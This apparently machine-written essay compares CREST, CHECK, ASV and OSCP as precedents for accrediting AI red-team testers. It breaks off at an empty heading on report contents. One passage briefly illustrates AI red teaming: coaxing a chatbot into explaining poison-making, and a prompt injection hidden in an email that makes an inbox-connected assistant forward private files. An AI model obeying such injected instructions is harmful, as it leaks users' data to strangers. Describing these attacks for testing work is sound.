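# Penetration-testing accreditation schemes as precedents for certifying AI testers

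## What accrediting a tester means

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find and report its weaknesses. Organisations often buy the test from a specialist firm, and buyers can use several schemes to identify testers they can rely on. CREST, an international membership body, accredits firms. The UK government approves firms and individual testers for public-sector work through its CHECK scheme. The payment-card industry keeps a list of Approved Scanning Vendors (ASVs), the companies that may run the external scans its rules require. Individual testers also earn personal certificates, and OSCP (Offensive Security Certified Professional) is among the best known. A similar market now exists for adversarial tests of AI systems, and in August 2026 CREST opened an accreditation for firms that sell them. Anyone who has to choose or certify an AI tester therefore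 now has a practical reason to ask how well the older schemes work.

### The buyer's problem

A short penetration-test report can mean that the system is secure after years of repeated testing and repair, or that the test was weak. *Misinterpreted* (2025), an essay by the testing firm Include Security, lists reasons a test might be weak: the scope was narrow, the time was too short, the test environment only partly worked, the client withheld the source code, or the testers lacked skill. An examination of the tester's ability addresses only the last of these, because the other four are terms of the engagement.

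Strahan (2020), co-founder of the testing firm Volkis, illustrates the difficulty with two testers. One finds all five vulnerabilities in a system, and the other finds five of the 25 in a different system. Both clients receive a report with five findings and are content, although the first tester's detection rate (the share of existing vulnerabilities found) is 100% and the second's is 20%. Nobody can calculate that rate on a live system, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the system has.

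The total number of flaws is known only on a planted-flaw target, a test system into which an examiner has deliberately put weaknesses. *Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing* used one, a login form with two serious flaws, to test seven freelancers hired from online marketplaces for between $20 and $400 each. All seven had overwhelmingly positive reviews. Five found neither flaw and two found one each, so the group made two detections out of a possible fourteen. This is thin evidence about the trade as a whole, because the flaws were peculiar (a misspelt line in the server's reply and a deliberately scrambled database query) and the paper puts the usual price of a test at $1,000 or more. The experiment does illustrate how little customer reviews show about a tester's skill, since the earlier buyers who left them didn't know how many flaws there were to find.

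Economists call a service like this a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) quotes Cathy Wessells as saying that, for such goods, "consumers place more trust in an independent third party" than in the producer's own claims, and that trust is the economic case for a scheme that vouches for testers.

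Buyers cannot see a tester's skill or effort, and this causes two different problems. If buyers cannot recognise skill, they offer a price that fits the average tester, and the good ones leave. Haroon Meer described penetration testing in 2012 as a "market for lemons" of this kind, according to tl;dr sec's *Buying Security*, a purchasing guide that draws on a survey of over a hundred security professionals. In that survey, sellers of tests had less confidence than buyers in the average vendor's quality. If buyers cannot observe effort, a provider can save money by doing less. Strahan calls this a "hidden action" problem, and *A Game Theoretic Economics Framework to understanding Information Security Oursourcing Market* (2005) models it for outsourced security services in general. An examination can reveal a tester's skill, but it cannot show that the tester worked hard on a particular job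 two years later.

Some buyers don't want testers to find problems. Include Security's essay opens with a client who demands a "clean report" to show to customers. Knowles, Baron and McGarr interviewed 54 providers, clients and scheme officials, mostly in the UK, for *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (2016), a study with the British Standards Institution that remains the fullest academic account of this market. One provider told them that clients "are just looking for a tick in the box". Michel (2017), in *The Validity of Penetration Tests*, likewise argues that compliance and market pressure make the results less valid. A buyer who wants few findings will not punish a tester for missing some, so the market corrects poor testing even less than the lemons story would suggest.

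Strahan considers three ways a careful buyer could check a tester's work directly, and finds none of them adequate. Hiring several firms to test the same system is expensive, and one comparison proves little. Building a private test system with planted flaws takes rare expertise and constant upkeep, and the result is a home-made certificate that is probably worse than OSCP. Auditing the tester's logs means reading gigabytes of data, and the buyer may still not know what the tester missed. One client interviewed by Knowles and colleagues said it feels as though "you need to be an expert yourself to buy an expert", and complained that vendors had little to show beyond their CREST or CHECK registration.

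### Tests, scans and red teaming

A credential is less informative when the name of the service it covers is used loosely, as happens in this trade. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's technical authority on cyber security, defines penetration testing in *CHECK penetration testing* as gaining assurance by trying to breach a system's security with "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". For example, a tester might find a forgotten default password on a print server, log in with it, and work from there to the payroll database.

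A vulnerability scan is an automated check of a system for known weaknesses, with little or no attempt by a person to break in. A tool might query every server that a retailer exposes to the internet and list those that run out-of-date software. NHS Digital's *Data Security Standard 9* distinguishes scans from penetration tests by intent: a scan produces a list of things to patch, while a penetration test has a goal, such as control of a privileged account. The card industry's data-security standard, PCI DSS, requires both, with scans every quarter and a penetration test at least once a year.

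Knowles and colleagues found no agreement in the trade on how much manual review turns a scan into a penetration test, or whether the difference is that a penetration test exploits the flaws it finds. Several providers did not exploit vulnerabilities by default. One client described the reports it received as "often basically a Nessus output in PDF format", Nessus being a widely used scanner. A scheme can help buyers who pay for a human attack and receive a scanner's output only if it distinguishes the two services, as CREST does by accrediting them as separate disciplines.

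AI red teaming is adversarial testing of an AI model, or of a system built on one, for security failures or harmful behaviour. For example, a red team might try to persuade a chatbot to explain how to make a poison. AI security testing is the part of this work that looks for ways to attack the AI system. In an attack called prompt injection, a tester might hide an instruction in an email so that an AI assistant with access to the inbox forwards private files to a stranger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, uses penetration testing as one of its models. It concludes that active adversarial testing, rather than checklist-based reviews, should be core to audits of security and misuse risks.

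### Firms, people and tools

A scheme can vouch for a firm, a person or a tool, but assurance about one does not automatically extend to the others. Strahan points out that if a scheme assesses firms by giving them a test system to attack, an unscrupulous firm will put its one good tester on the trial and give the paid work to new graduates. The buyer then takes one person's performance as evidence about the whole firm. A personal certificate doesn't cover the tester's employer, which may allow an excellent tester only two days for a job that needs ten. Approving a tool gives little assurance that the operator pointed it at the right machines or understood the output.

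CHECK partly addresses this by restricting whom a firm can put on a test team. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) allows only registered CHECK Team Leaders and CHECK Team Members, the scheme's two grades of tester, and makes one named leader responsible for each test. It also requires the firm to agree a realistic amount of time with the customer, which matters because a report can be short for lack of time rather than lack of skill.

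Schemes also differ in the evidence they accept. Process evidence consists of policies, methods, records and sample reports describing how a firm says it works. An assessor can review it from a desk, and it suits checks on things like complaints handling and the protection of client data. But a written method may only loosely describe what testers do, as interviews by Knowles and colleagues suggest. At the time, both CREST and CHECK reviewed a firm's written methodology before admitting it, yet providers who had to describe their methodology gave answers such as "whatever's available" and "a combination of everybody's". These answers do not prove that either scheme's review failed, because not all of the providers belonged to accredited firms (18 of the 32 worked for CREST members and 10 for CHECK companies).

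Qualifications and experience are evidence of what a person has done in the past. CREST certifies individuals separately from accrediting firms, and the three main levels of its individual certificates were at that time aimed at testers with an estimated 2,500, 6,000 and 10,000 hours of experience. CHECK requires its testers to hold professional titles from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. Such evidence filters out beginners, but it is less good at distinguishing a tester who kept improving over ten years from one who stopped improving after the first.

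Demonstrated skill is performance on a test target, which the scheme observes or marks. A credential's name may not show whether it requires any. The Certified Ethical Hacker certificate and OSCP are both held by individuals and listed in job advertisements, but in 2016 Certified Ethical Hacker used only multiple-choice questions, while OSCP required candidates to break into machines in a virtual laboratory. The employers and testers whom Knowles and colleagues interviewed thought more highly of OSCP for that reason.

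| Scheme | Vouches for | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CREST accreditation | Firm | Process evidence, with technical assessments in some cases |
| CHECK | Firm and its named testers | Process evidence; testers' qualifications and experience |
| ASV | Firm and its scanning tool | Demonstrated performance in a trial scan |
| OSCP | Person | Demonstrated skill in a practical examination |

The entries are simplifications. Glover, a CREST official, told Computer Weekly that CREST accredits firms by "looking at their policies, processes and procedures", and that it also carries out on-site audits and, "where appropriate", technical assessments. The ASV programme looks at the company as well as the product, but its product trial sets it apart. The PCI Security Standards Council runs the card industry's security standards, and its *Approved Scanning Vendors* explains that the Council tests a vendor's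 scanning product before listing the vendor, and that vendors need fresh approval every year.

CHECK dates from the 1990s by some accounts and had certainly run for over a decade by 2016. CREST dates its own work from 2006. The ASV programme and OSCP were established by the time Knowles and colleagues described the market in 2016. The four schemes get their authority from different sources, which affects what each can require. The government backs CHECK as both regulator and customer. The ASV list has force because card-industry contracts penalise merchants who do not comply. CREST and OSCP depend more on acceptance by buyers and employers, although some official and industry guidance also points to CREST.

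### Accreditation and certification

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard on terms for checking whether things meet requirements, distinguishes two terms that the security trade treats as near-synonyms, certification and accreditation. Certification is an independent third party's statement that a product, service, person or organisation meets specified requirements. Accreditation is a third party's statement that a body carrying out such checks has shown "competence, impartiality and consistent operation" in particular checking activities. For example, a motorcycle helmet receives certification, while the laboratory that tests it receives accreditation.

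On this reading, OSCP is clearly a certification. An ASV comes close to an accredited body, since it checks merchants' systems against a written requirement, though the Council prefers the word "approved". An ordinary penetration-testing firm is harder to classify because it looks for weaknesses, often without a stated requirement that the client's system can pass or fail. CREST's recognition of such a firm could reasonably be called a certification of its service under the standard.

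The penetration-testing industry does not consistently distinguish accreditation from certification. CREST itself is consistent in saying that it accredits companies and certifies professionals. But Counter Terror Business' *CREST* describes the body as giving "accreditations" to both organisations and individuals. DNV Cyber's *We are CREST accredited* uses "accredited" for the status that Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity calls "CREST certified", and TrustedSec (2025) used both words for it in a single press release. CREST's usage suggests a workable convention: firm accreditation for a company, individual certificate for a person, and tool approval for a product that has passed its trial.

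Whichever term a scheme uses, its statement covers only the scheme's requirements. ISO/IEC notes that such a statement does not by itself carry a legal guarantee. The PCI Security Standards Council says that approval means a vendor has met its requirements, and that it does not endorse the vendor's business practices. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer’s Guide* (2024) tells customers that membership does not guarantee that using a firm is free of security risk, and that NCSC has not assessed any member's ability to analyse specialist technologies, such as industrial control systems. A buyer with such a system has to check separately that a firm can analyse it.

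A credential's value to a buyer therefore depends on what the scheme verifies and whether that predicts a good test. Scheme documents largely answer the first question. There is much less evidence on the second, which concerns predictive validity, or how well holding a credential predicts the quality of later work. Knowles and colleagues reviewed the academic literature and found no empirical review of how effective penetration testing is in practice, let alone of whether accredited testers do it better. Their interviews offered a discouraging hint, since clients often could not tell providers apart, even among some that held CHECK or CREST status.

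## How CREST accredits penetration-testing firms

CREST accredits penetration-testing firms mainly on the basis of documents. The firm describes how it runs a test, sends supporting policies and templates, and commits to keep working that way. CREST employees review the file and decide. The ordinary application does not include a test in which the firm attacks a practice system. More than 500 companies are now members, according to CREST's *About Membership*.

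### Company and service requirements

A firm applying for CREST accreditation has to meet one set of requirements for the company and another for the service it sells. CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards* lists nine services, including penetration testing, vulnerability assessment and incident response. CREST overhauled its standards in 2025 and made them public for the first time, according to Security Boulevard's *CREST Penetration Testing* (2025). Anyone can get them by filling in a short form, so buyers can now check what accreditation requires before relying on it.

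The company-wide requirements cover how the firm runs its business, including staff vetting, use of contractors, quality, information security, contracts and complaints. A firm completes this part once, and it carries over to every service the firm applies for. In July 2026, CREST added a section to these requirements on the firm's own use of AI, and an annex to the penetration-testing standard on AI-enabled testing (CREST, 2026).

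CREST's 2025 penetration-testing standard has six domains. King summarises them in *Introducing the new CREST Penetration Testing Accreditation Standard*, written for Sentrium, a member firm whose director helped CREST develop the standard. Preparation covers contracts, confidentiality agreements and briefing the client. Scoping covers the client's requirements and how the two sides will communicate during the test. Execution requires a clearly defined methodology and clear procedures for exploiting the weaknesses the firm finds. Reporting requires quality checks and a defined system for rating the severity of findings. The people domain includes technical expertise and continuous learning, and the tools domain requires tools to be up to date and secure.

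The tools domain also calls for an effective blend of automated and manual techniques, so CREST has grounds to refuse a firm that sells a scanner's output as a penetration test. However, King mentions no minimum amount of manual work, and an assessor who has only the firm's written method will struggle to tell how much of the testing is manual in practice.

### From application to decision

The firm pays an application fee of £1,200, according to CREST's *The Accreditation Pathway*, and uploads its evidence. The fee covers the first assessment and one resubmission. The forms suggest examples of evidence, but according to CREST's *Membership FAQs*, applicants may choose whatever best shows how they work, with client details removed. CREST reviews the application within six weeks and may ask for clarification. A rejected firm can appeal to a committee assembled for the case, whose members CREST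 and the firm agree on beforehand. An accepted firm pays a joining fee and an annual subscription, and then appears on CREST's website.

CREST's older guidance to applicants is the most concrete source on what counts as evidence, although the thresholds may have changed since the 2025 revision. For example, to show that it has professional indemnity insurance, a firm submits its certificate or a signed statement from its broker. CREST rejects applications with cover below £500,000. Cover between £500,000 and £2.5 million counts as a "minor exception", and CREST allows only three of these per application.

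CREST reviews a firm's template for client contracts rather than the terms of particular jobs. The template must cover matters such as insurance, the law and who signs off the work. The firm also submits a complaints policy with a clear path for escalation and a process for regular review. A firm without one may adapt CREST's own. Staff vetting must meet BS 7858, a British standard for security screening.

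None of this shows whether the firm's testers find vulnerabilities. The firm's testing methodology is more relevant, but CREST leaves firms a good deal of freedom in choosing it. According to the same guidance, CREST does not mandate a methodology because no standards exist at that level of detail and because members should have some choice in how they work. The assessor checks that the firm has processes to scope a job correctly, stay within the law, keep its testers to the agreed scope and protect client information. Two firms could pass these checks and still test the same web application very differently.

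After the decision, CREST treats the documents as commitments. If a client later complains, it compares what the firm did with what the firm had described. The more detail applicants provide, the better CREST can support them in an investigation. This gives them a reason not to submit a vague methodology, which might otherwise seem safer because it is harder to breach.

Membership lasts 12 months, and a firm renews it by paying the subscription and confirming that it still complies. Under CREST's *Business Terms and Conditions* (2025), accredited firms must also undergo a full re-assessment every three years and report any material change that might invalidate an accreditation. CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2024) also requires them to notify CREST within 30 days when a consultant leaves. These rules matter most for small firms. If a firm of six testers loses its best two shortly after a full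 assessment, CREST should hear about it within a month, but nearly three years may pass before the next full assessment.

### Who does the testing

When CREST accredits a firm, it has "no mandatory requirement for individuals to be CREST qualified". It assesses staff on their skills and experience or on any qualifications they hold. CREST also tells applicants that a firm lacking industry or individual certifications can still be accredited if it has suitable alternative measures and controls. The firm must, however, list everyone who delivers the service in a register of skilled persons.

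There is a reasonable case for this policy. A tester with ten years' experience and an OSCP certificate doesn't become more competent by sitting another body's examination, and a firm in a country where few people take CREST's examinations can still apply. But a buyer can't tell from the firm's badge what any particular tester has shown in an examination. The 2024 code defines a "consultant" as someone whom the member company itself deems appropriately qualified for the job.

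CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2023) distinguished "accredited" members, which had passed an audit of their processes and methods, from "approved" members, which had also demonstrated that they had skilled and competent consultants. The 2024 code merged the two into a single accredited status that includes the consultants' competence. However, the definition of accreditation in the November 2025 business terms lists quality processes, data handling, technical methodologies and any other criteria CREST requires, but not consultants. This may just be untidy drafting. Either way, buyers no longer have a label that separates evidence about a firm's procedures from evidence about its people.

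The code offers a partial remedy for work that counts as a "CREST Assignment". The firm must give the client details of the qualifications held by the people who scope, carry out and sign off the work, and a suitably qualified consultant must lead each task. These duties apply only where the contract or tender documents refer to CREST, a condition buyers can miss. A company that picks a firm from CREST's website but signs a contract that doesn't mention CREST may get the same testers and the same report, but it cannot rely on those duties. A firm that is not working under CREST's rules has to say so in the tender or contract, so buyers should check for that statement.

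### Where CREST checks more than documents

CREST adds a further check for two related services. For vulnerability assessment, this is a technical assessment that CREST describes as a test of the firm's capability and use of tools. For a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack, it is a virtual on-site audit to verify that the firm uses the procedures it submitted. CREST began offering the audit remotely during the Covid-19 pandemic. Within six months of the application, a qualified auditor reviews documents, interviews staff and tours the site by remote link.

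CREST still described both extra steps in November 2025, and both services remain on its current list of standards. Under its September 2025 complaints process, CREST may also audit a firm's security operations centre on site when someone complains about the firm.

Oddly, a firm has to demonstrate that it can run a vulnerability scan, yet it can win accreditation for penetration testing, which is harder and more manual, on the basis of documents. This is probably partly because scans are easier to assess. An examiner can compare a scan with a list of known weaknesses, while two good penetration testers may take different routes through the same network. But OSCP's practical examination suggests that it is possible to test penetration-testing skill directly. CREST's own *Defensible Penetration Test* (2022) criticised an earlier guide to security testing for giving no clear guidance on how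 to measure skill.

CREST can check more than a penetration-testing firm's paperwork. Its terms allow it to verify a member's methods, and its *Accreditation* page reserves the right to audit any applicant on site. Reserving that right is a weaker safeguard than auditing every applicant, because a firm whose documents look good may never be audited.

### Conduct and complaints

Every firm signs the code of conduct, and individual consultants have a separate code. A firm may accept only work it is competent to do, and it must disclose any interest in products it recommends. On a CREST Assignment, it must object in writing if the client's requirement is unrealistic, or if the client overrules its advice in a way that would cause danger or loss. This duty gives a tester some support against a client who wants a "clean report" or allows two days for a ten-day job, although the client can still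 ignore the objection.

A dissatisfied client should first try to resolve the matter with the firm. If that fails, the client can turn to CREST, which acknowledges complaints within three working days and expects to deal with most within eight weeks. Under CREST's *Complaints Handling Process* (2025), the head of governance and legal investigates and the chief executive oversees the investigation. CREST compares the firm's behaviour with the code and the firm's application, sends the firm an initial view, considers its response and, where appropriate, agrees actions and deadlines. It can ask outside experts to review the recommendations if the client and the firm both accept the choice of experts. CREST also has a whistleblowing route for anyone who knows of misconduct by a member firm or certified individual.

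The firm has a good deal of influence over this process. It must agree to the procedure CREST will apply, and when outside experts take part, CREST agrees the final recommendations with the firm and sends the complainant a summary. CREST's *Complaints Process* (2022) barred anyone previously involved in the subject of a complaint from making, reviewing or approving the decision. The 2025 version drops this rule for the original decision, although senior managers who took part in that decision must stay out of an appeal.

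CREST's rules allow it to suspend or expel a firm immediately, remove it from the website, bar it from reapplying, bar its staff from CREST examinations and reclaim the cost of the investigation. A firm facing suspension or expulsion can appeal to CREST's International Council. CREST may inform "appropriate third parties" of an expulsion, but it otherwise keeps its findings confidential, and its process does not provide for a public register of upheld complaints. A buyer could notice that a firm had disappeared from the website without learning why. If CREST upheld a complaint but only told the firm to improve, later buyers would see no sign of it.

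A missed vulnerability doesn't in itself breach the code. CREST states that it "does not underwrite the result" of its members' services. Suppose criminals break into a shop's payment system a month after a test found nothing wrong. The shop would have a strong complaint if the testing firm had skipped steps in its own methodology or used an unqualified tester, but a weak one if a qualified tester had followed the methodology and missed the flaw.

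### Fees, votes and independence

The obvious objection to the scheme is that CREST judges the firms that pay it. CREST collects the application fee whatever the outcome, but only approved firms pay the joining fee and yearly subscription, so it loses income when it refuses a firm. It also promotes membership partly as a source of sales leads.

Accredited firms can also vote at CREST's general meetings, stand for its regional councils and potentially reach the International Council, which hears appeals against expulsion. An expelled firm's appeal may therefore be heard by people from competing firms, who could be too harsh on a rival or too lenient towards a fellow member. The involvement of Sentrium's director in the penetration-testing standard is a mild example of the same overlap. It makes sense for practitioners to help write a standard because they know the work best, but they also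 have to meet its requirements.

The code forbids firms to disparage CREST or publish anything derogatory to it, and CREST decides "in its sole discretion" what counts as an objectionable depiction. Firms that have been through CREST's assessments know most about how rigorous they are, but risk their status if they criticise the assessments in public. Members' favourable comments are therefore weak evidence of rigour.

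CREST's main safeguard is to keep members away from individual applications. Its guidance limits access to its accreditors and, occasionally, the head of governance and legal, which excludes council members and examination assessors. CREST is a not-for-profit body and describes its executives as employees "and therefore impartial". On the question of money, CREST says that subscriptions maintain and improve its standards, and that publishing those standards lets buyers see how it assesses providers.

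The separation protects well against the risk that an established firm might read a newcomer's methods or block its entry. It protects less well against the influence of income, because CREST's employees share the organisation's interest in keeping subscriptions coming in. Member firms have a reason to want strict entry, since a badge is worth less to them if every competitor can get one. They have much less reason to want strict treatment of existing members, so the three-yearly re-assessment and the complaints process are better tests of CREST's independence than the first application.

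Figures for refusals, failed re-assessments and expulsions would help settle the question. CREST says, without giving rates, that firms which complete one of its preparatory stages succeed more often than firms which apply directly, so some applicants must fail.

### The Pathway for new firms

The preparatory stages are called Pathway and Pathway+. CREST (2025) presented them in July 2025 as a route for firms that were not ready for full accreditation, although its code already covered such firms in 2024. A firm has two years to move from Pathway to Pathway+, and another two to become an accredited member. CREST can extend the second period or move the firm back a stage.

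| Stage | Fee | What the firm does | What CREST reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | £250 a year | Registers and signs the code of conduct | Basic company details |
| Pathway+ | £1,500 a year | Assesses itself against the company standard and at least one service standard | No independent review of the self-assessment |
| Accredited member | £1,200 to apply, then joining and annual fees | Submits evidence and registers its skilled staff | Full company and service requirements |

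The arrangement helps a young firm find the gaps in its procedures before it pays for a formal assessment. But buyers may see a CREST logo and assume that CREST has assessed the firm's work. To prevent this, CREST allows a Pathway firm to describe itself only as a "CREST Pathway organisation" and requires its website to state that it is aiming for accredited membership but does not have it. A firm that breaks these rules loses its status and may have to wait up to five years before reapplying.

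*CREST Accredited*, a blog post by the technology firm Intercity, blurs the distinction between registration and accreditation. It announces that the company is "CREST Pathway Accredited" and says it sought accreditation to give customers independent proof of its standards. A Pathway registration provides no such proof about the firm's services. CREST's complaints process doesn't cover firms at either preparatory stage, so an unhappy client can only send feedback, which CREST will consider when it reviews the firm's progress.

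### Banks and other regulated buyers

CREST accreditation is voluntary for most firms, but some regulated work is open only to testers with recognised credentials. The best-known examples are in finance. In a threat-led penetration test, the testers gather intelligence about who is likely to attack a particular bank, then imitate those attackers' methods. CBEST is the Bank of England's scheme for such tests, and CREST identifies the members that qualify for it in its directory. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Implementation Guide* (2024) describes another threat-led framework for the financial sector, for which CREST has also offered accreditation.

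Personal certificates count for more in intelligence-led testing than in ordinary penetration testing. "Certified individuals" is the first item CREST lists for review in intelligence-led testing, and it isn't on the list for ordinary penetration testing. CREST also warns applicants that some schemes may set their own certification requirements for individuals, and that some include an interview. A firm's ordinary CREST accreditation is therefore not enough to show that it can test a bank under CBEST.

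Other authorities use the same model. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority has a scheme called Assure for suppliers that audit aviation organisations' cyber security, and CREST's directory marks the members that take part. It also marks firms that meet an NCSC standard for responding to cyber incidents.

The European Union takes a broader approach in its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025. DORA requires some of these firms to undergo threat-led tests, normally at least every three years. Under Article 27, testers must be of the highest suitability and reputability, have professional indemnity insurance, and provide an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the risks of the test. They must also either hold certification from an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework.

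Article 27 does not mention CREST. CREST (International) is a British company, so its accreditation doesn't obviously count as certification from a body in a member state, but a firm that has signed its codes has a plausible case under the alternative, which is adherence to formal codes of conduct or ethical frameworks. The firm would still have to separately demonstrate specific expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red-team testing.

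## How the UK government approves CHECK teams

CREST lets a penetration-testing firm choose its own methodology, but under CHECK the UK government's NCSC prescribes how firms run a test and reads some of their reports. NCSC sets out the rules in its Scheme Standard, which has separate parts on the company, the testing method and the report. Version 1.1 dates from November 2024, and NCSC reviews the document every autumn.

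### Who uses CHECK

The NCSC developed CHECK for central government departments, other public-sector bodies and critical national infrastructure, such as power and water companies. Official guidance more often recommends that these buyers use CHECK than requires them to. The government's *IT Health Check (ITHC)* guidance, last updated in February 2022, covers organisations that connect to the Public Services Network, which links public bodies. Under it, central government organisations "should" choose a CHECK firm, while others, such as local councils, may use a firm recognised by CREST, the Tiger Scheme or the Cyber Scheme.

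Teams that build online government services have slightly more choice. Under *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, guidance last updated in October 2024, they must run penetration tests, but a team hiring an outside tester "should" use either a CHECK team or people accredited to equivalent levels. *How to arrange and manage penetration tests* describes how the housing and local government ministry (MHCLG) applies this. The ministry buys external tests through CHECK, but its own security staff can do a test instead if its technical design authority agrees.

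*A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* (Cradduck, 2025), written for Pen Test Partners, a firm that sells CHECK tests, calls CHECK mandatory for any system that handles information marked OFFICIAL or above. OFFICIAL is the government's lowest classification and covers most of its work, so on this reading almost every government system would need a CHECK test. Government guidance doesn't require CHECK tests that widely, although a department's own policy or a contract may.

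### What the firm needs

A firm that wants to join emails NCSC and waits for an invitation. NCSC opens applications only as it needs to, according to *Becoming a CHECK Provider* by The Cyber Scheme, one of the bodies that run technical exams for CHECK testers. An invited firm has four weeks to apply, and membership is free.

The firm needs at least one qualified Team Leader. It must also submit two recent penetration-test reports that a proposed Team Leader wrote for a company, according to The Cyber Scheme's *The CHECK Scheme* (2025). Knowles and colleagues had already recorded in 2016 that applicants had to provide examples of previous reports. Real reports show an assessor more of a firm's work than policies and templates do. But the firm chooses which two to send, and the assessor can't compare them with the systems the testers examined.

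The firm must have a Cyber Essentials Plus certificate for every system that stores information about its customers' tests. Cyber Essentials is a government-backed standard for basic security, and the "Plus" level adds a check by an outside assessor. The certificate helps protect test reports, which would be valuable to an attacker, but it does not measure how well the firm tests.

NCSC wants to know whom to hold responsible when something goes wrong, so the firm must name people for three roles. The Service Owner is responsible for the whole CHECK service, keeps the firm's records up to date and sends NCSC an annual management report. The Technical Lead is responsible for the quality of tests and reports, acts on NCSC's feedback and makes sure testers keep learning. NCSC normally expects an experienced penetration tester in this role but doesn't require one. A Team Leader is responsible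 for each test.

Team Leaders must be permanent employees of the firm. Team Members may be subcontractors, but they cannot do CHECK work for another CHECK company at the same time. These rules prevent several firms from qualifying by sharing one expert. The firm must also carry out CHECK tests regularly, so it cannot keep its status only for marketing.

All CHECK testers need at least SC clearance, a level of government vetting. NCSC checks that they hold it but doesn't sponsor every clearance, and it tells buyers to confirm for themselves that clearances are valid. NCSC also looks for certain criminal convictions, such as fraud, and runs a basic credit check, though a poor credit result doesn't necessarily keep a firm out.

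### From examinations to professional titles

Until November 2024, a tester qualified for CHECK by passing an approved technical examination. Version 1.1 of the Standard replaced this requirement with a professional title in security testing from the UK Cyber Security Council. Existing Team Leaders had until 31 March 2025 to obtain the title and Team Members until 31 March 2026, according to CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing*. Anyone who missed their deadline could no longer work in the scheme.

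| Role | Minimum title | Technical examinations that count towards it |
|---|---|---|
| CHECK Team Leader | Principal | CREST Certified Tester; Cyber Scheme Team Leader |
| CHECK Team Member | Practitioner | CREST Registered Penetration Tester; Cyber Scheme Team Member |

A third title, Chartered, is above Principal and also qualifies its holder to be a Team Leader.

The Council still relies on examinations for evidence of technical skill, which it calls "Competence A", and accepts a pass in an approved examination as proof. NCSC matched the old examinations to the new titles, and CREST explains that a pass covers most of the technical requirements. The title application then covers the non-technical competences and an overall review. Without the examination, a candidate could obtain a title by describing their experience, without showing an examiner that they could break into a system.

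Cradduck describes the title as an assessment of professionalism, ethical conduct and commitment to learning, and points out that it makes testers accountable to a body other than their employer. This accountability matters most for Team Leaders, who have to tell customers when a proposed test makes no sense. There is no obvious reason to expect the title to make anyone better at finding vulnerabilities.

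Sources disagree about how recent the technical evidence has to be. CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)* says that testers must hold a valid technical certificate for as long as they hold the title, and must pass a recognised examination every three years. Cradduck's *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme* (2025) says that a certificate valid on the day of the application covers the tester for the next three years, even if it expires in the meantime. Suppose a tester passed in January 2023 and applied for a title in December 2025, a month before her certificate expired. She would have to retake the examination in January 2026 under CREST's account, but could wait until December 2028 under Cradduck's, almost six years after she last passed.

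CREST sells the examinations and so gains from the stricter reading, but it cites the Council's June 2025 statement. Cradduck concedes that the rules have "some grey area". CREST's reading is probably safer for a tester to follow.

Testers will also have to complete 75 hours of professional development every three years, although the Council was still working out the details when CREST described the requirement. NCSC separately expects each Team Leader to attend at least two of its masterclasses or events a year.

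The primary Team Leader, who is accountable for the job, must be qualified in the relevant discipline, either infrastructure or web applications. CREST says that a firm may enter a Team Leader on NCSC's system only under the discipline of the examination they passed to earn the title. Someone who wants to lead both kinds of test must pass both examinations.

### A web test under the rules

Suppose a government department hires a CHECK firm to test a farm grants website that is about to launch. Farmers will use the site to apply, caseworkers will approve the applications, and administrators will manage the accounts.

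The job begins with a scoping meeting. The department brings technical staff who know the system and the people responsible for the risk, and the firm brings a Team Leader. They agree which system to test, which threats matter, what technology the site uses and what types of test to run. NCSC expects the department to hand over its security documents, such as a network diagram, and any current vulnerability assessment. Real attackers may not have these, but with them testers can spend less time learning how the system is laid out.

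If the department asks for something unwise, such as a test next week even though its developers plan to replace the login system next month, the firm must explain why this won't help and suggest an alternative. If the department insists, the firm must record its advice and the department's decision in the report. The department might also forbid the testers to touch the live payment system in case they break it. The firm must then assess that system some other way, perhaps by comparing its software versions with lists of known flaws.

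Once testing starts, the firm must test for "all obvious potential vulnerabilities" within the agreed scope. NCSC illustrates this phrase with a list of minimum activities for each kind of test. On the grants website, the testers have to:

- find the endpoints, which are the addresses where the site accepts requests
- assess the site for vulnerabilities
- cover the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of the most serious security risks in web applications
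- exploit the vulnerabilities they find
- explore what an attacker could do after getting in, such as gaining more privileges or copying data

Testers must also test the site as different kinds of user. Logged in as a farmer, a tester might change the application number in the web address to see whether the site displays a neighbour's bank details. NCSC names two attacks that testers must try. In cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code that runs in another person's browser. A tester could type a short script into the box for the farm's name and see whether it runs when a caseworker opens the application. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend, such as one that approves a grant. Testers also need access to the servers that run the site to look for faults such as accounts with excessive privileges.

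During the test, the testers may not take sensitive data off the department's network unless it will go in the report. Afterwards they remove the accounts, scripts and files they created, as far as possible, and the department checks that they have done so.

For an infrastructure test, the firm must map the network, scan it for open ports and identify the services running on them before moving on to vulnerability assessment, exploitation and the steps an attacker would take afterwards. (According to a footnote, NCSC based its definitions of these activities on text generated by a Perplexity language model.) Testers must also try a representative selection of weak passwords and examine the links between networks that have different security procedures. On a large network, they may test a sample. NCSC requires only that the sample be appropriate, while the *IT Health Check (ITHC)* guidance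 sets a minimum of 10% of the organisation's devices.

Testers may use automated tools to cover more ground, but NCSC warns that "heavy reliance on such tools without providing sufficient interpretation" falls below the standard. This warning appears only in the annex on infrastructure tests. Web testers could hardly rely on scanners alone either, because the web annex requires them to exploit vulnerabilities and the reporting rules require testers to confirm each vulnerability wherever possible. A firm that ran a scanner against the grants website and just sent the department the output would break both requirements.

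These rules leave a lot to the individual tester's judgment. Two people can both "test with different user roles", one by trying every page as every type of user and the other by trying three pages as one type of user. Supervision may not prevent such differences. NCSC's older *Service Provision Guidelines* required a Team Leader to be on site for the whole test. The current Standard requires the primary Team Leader to be contactable throughout, which suits remote work but allows a Team Member to test for long stretches without anyone more senior watching.

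### What the report contains

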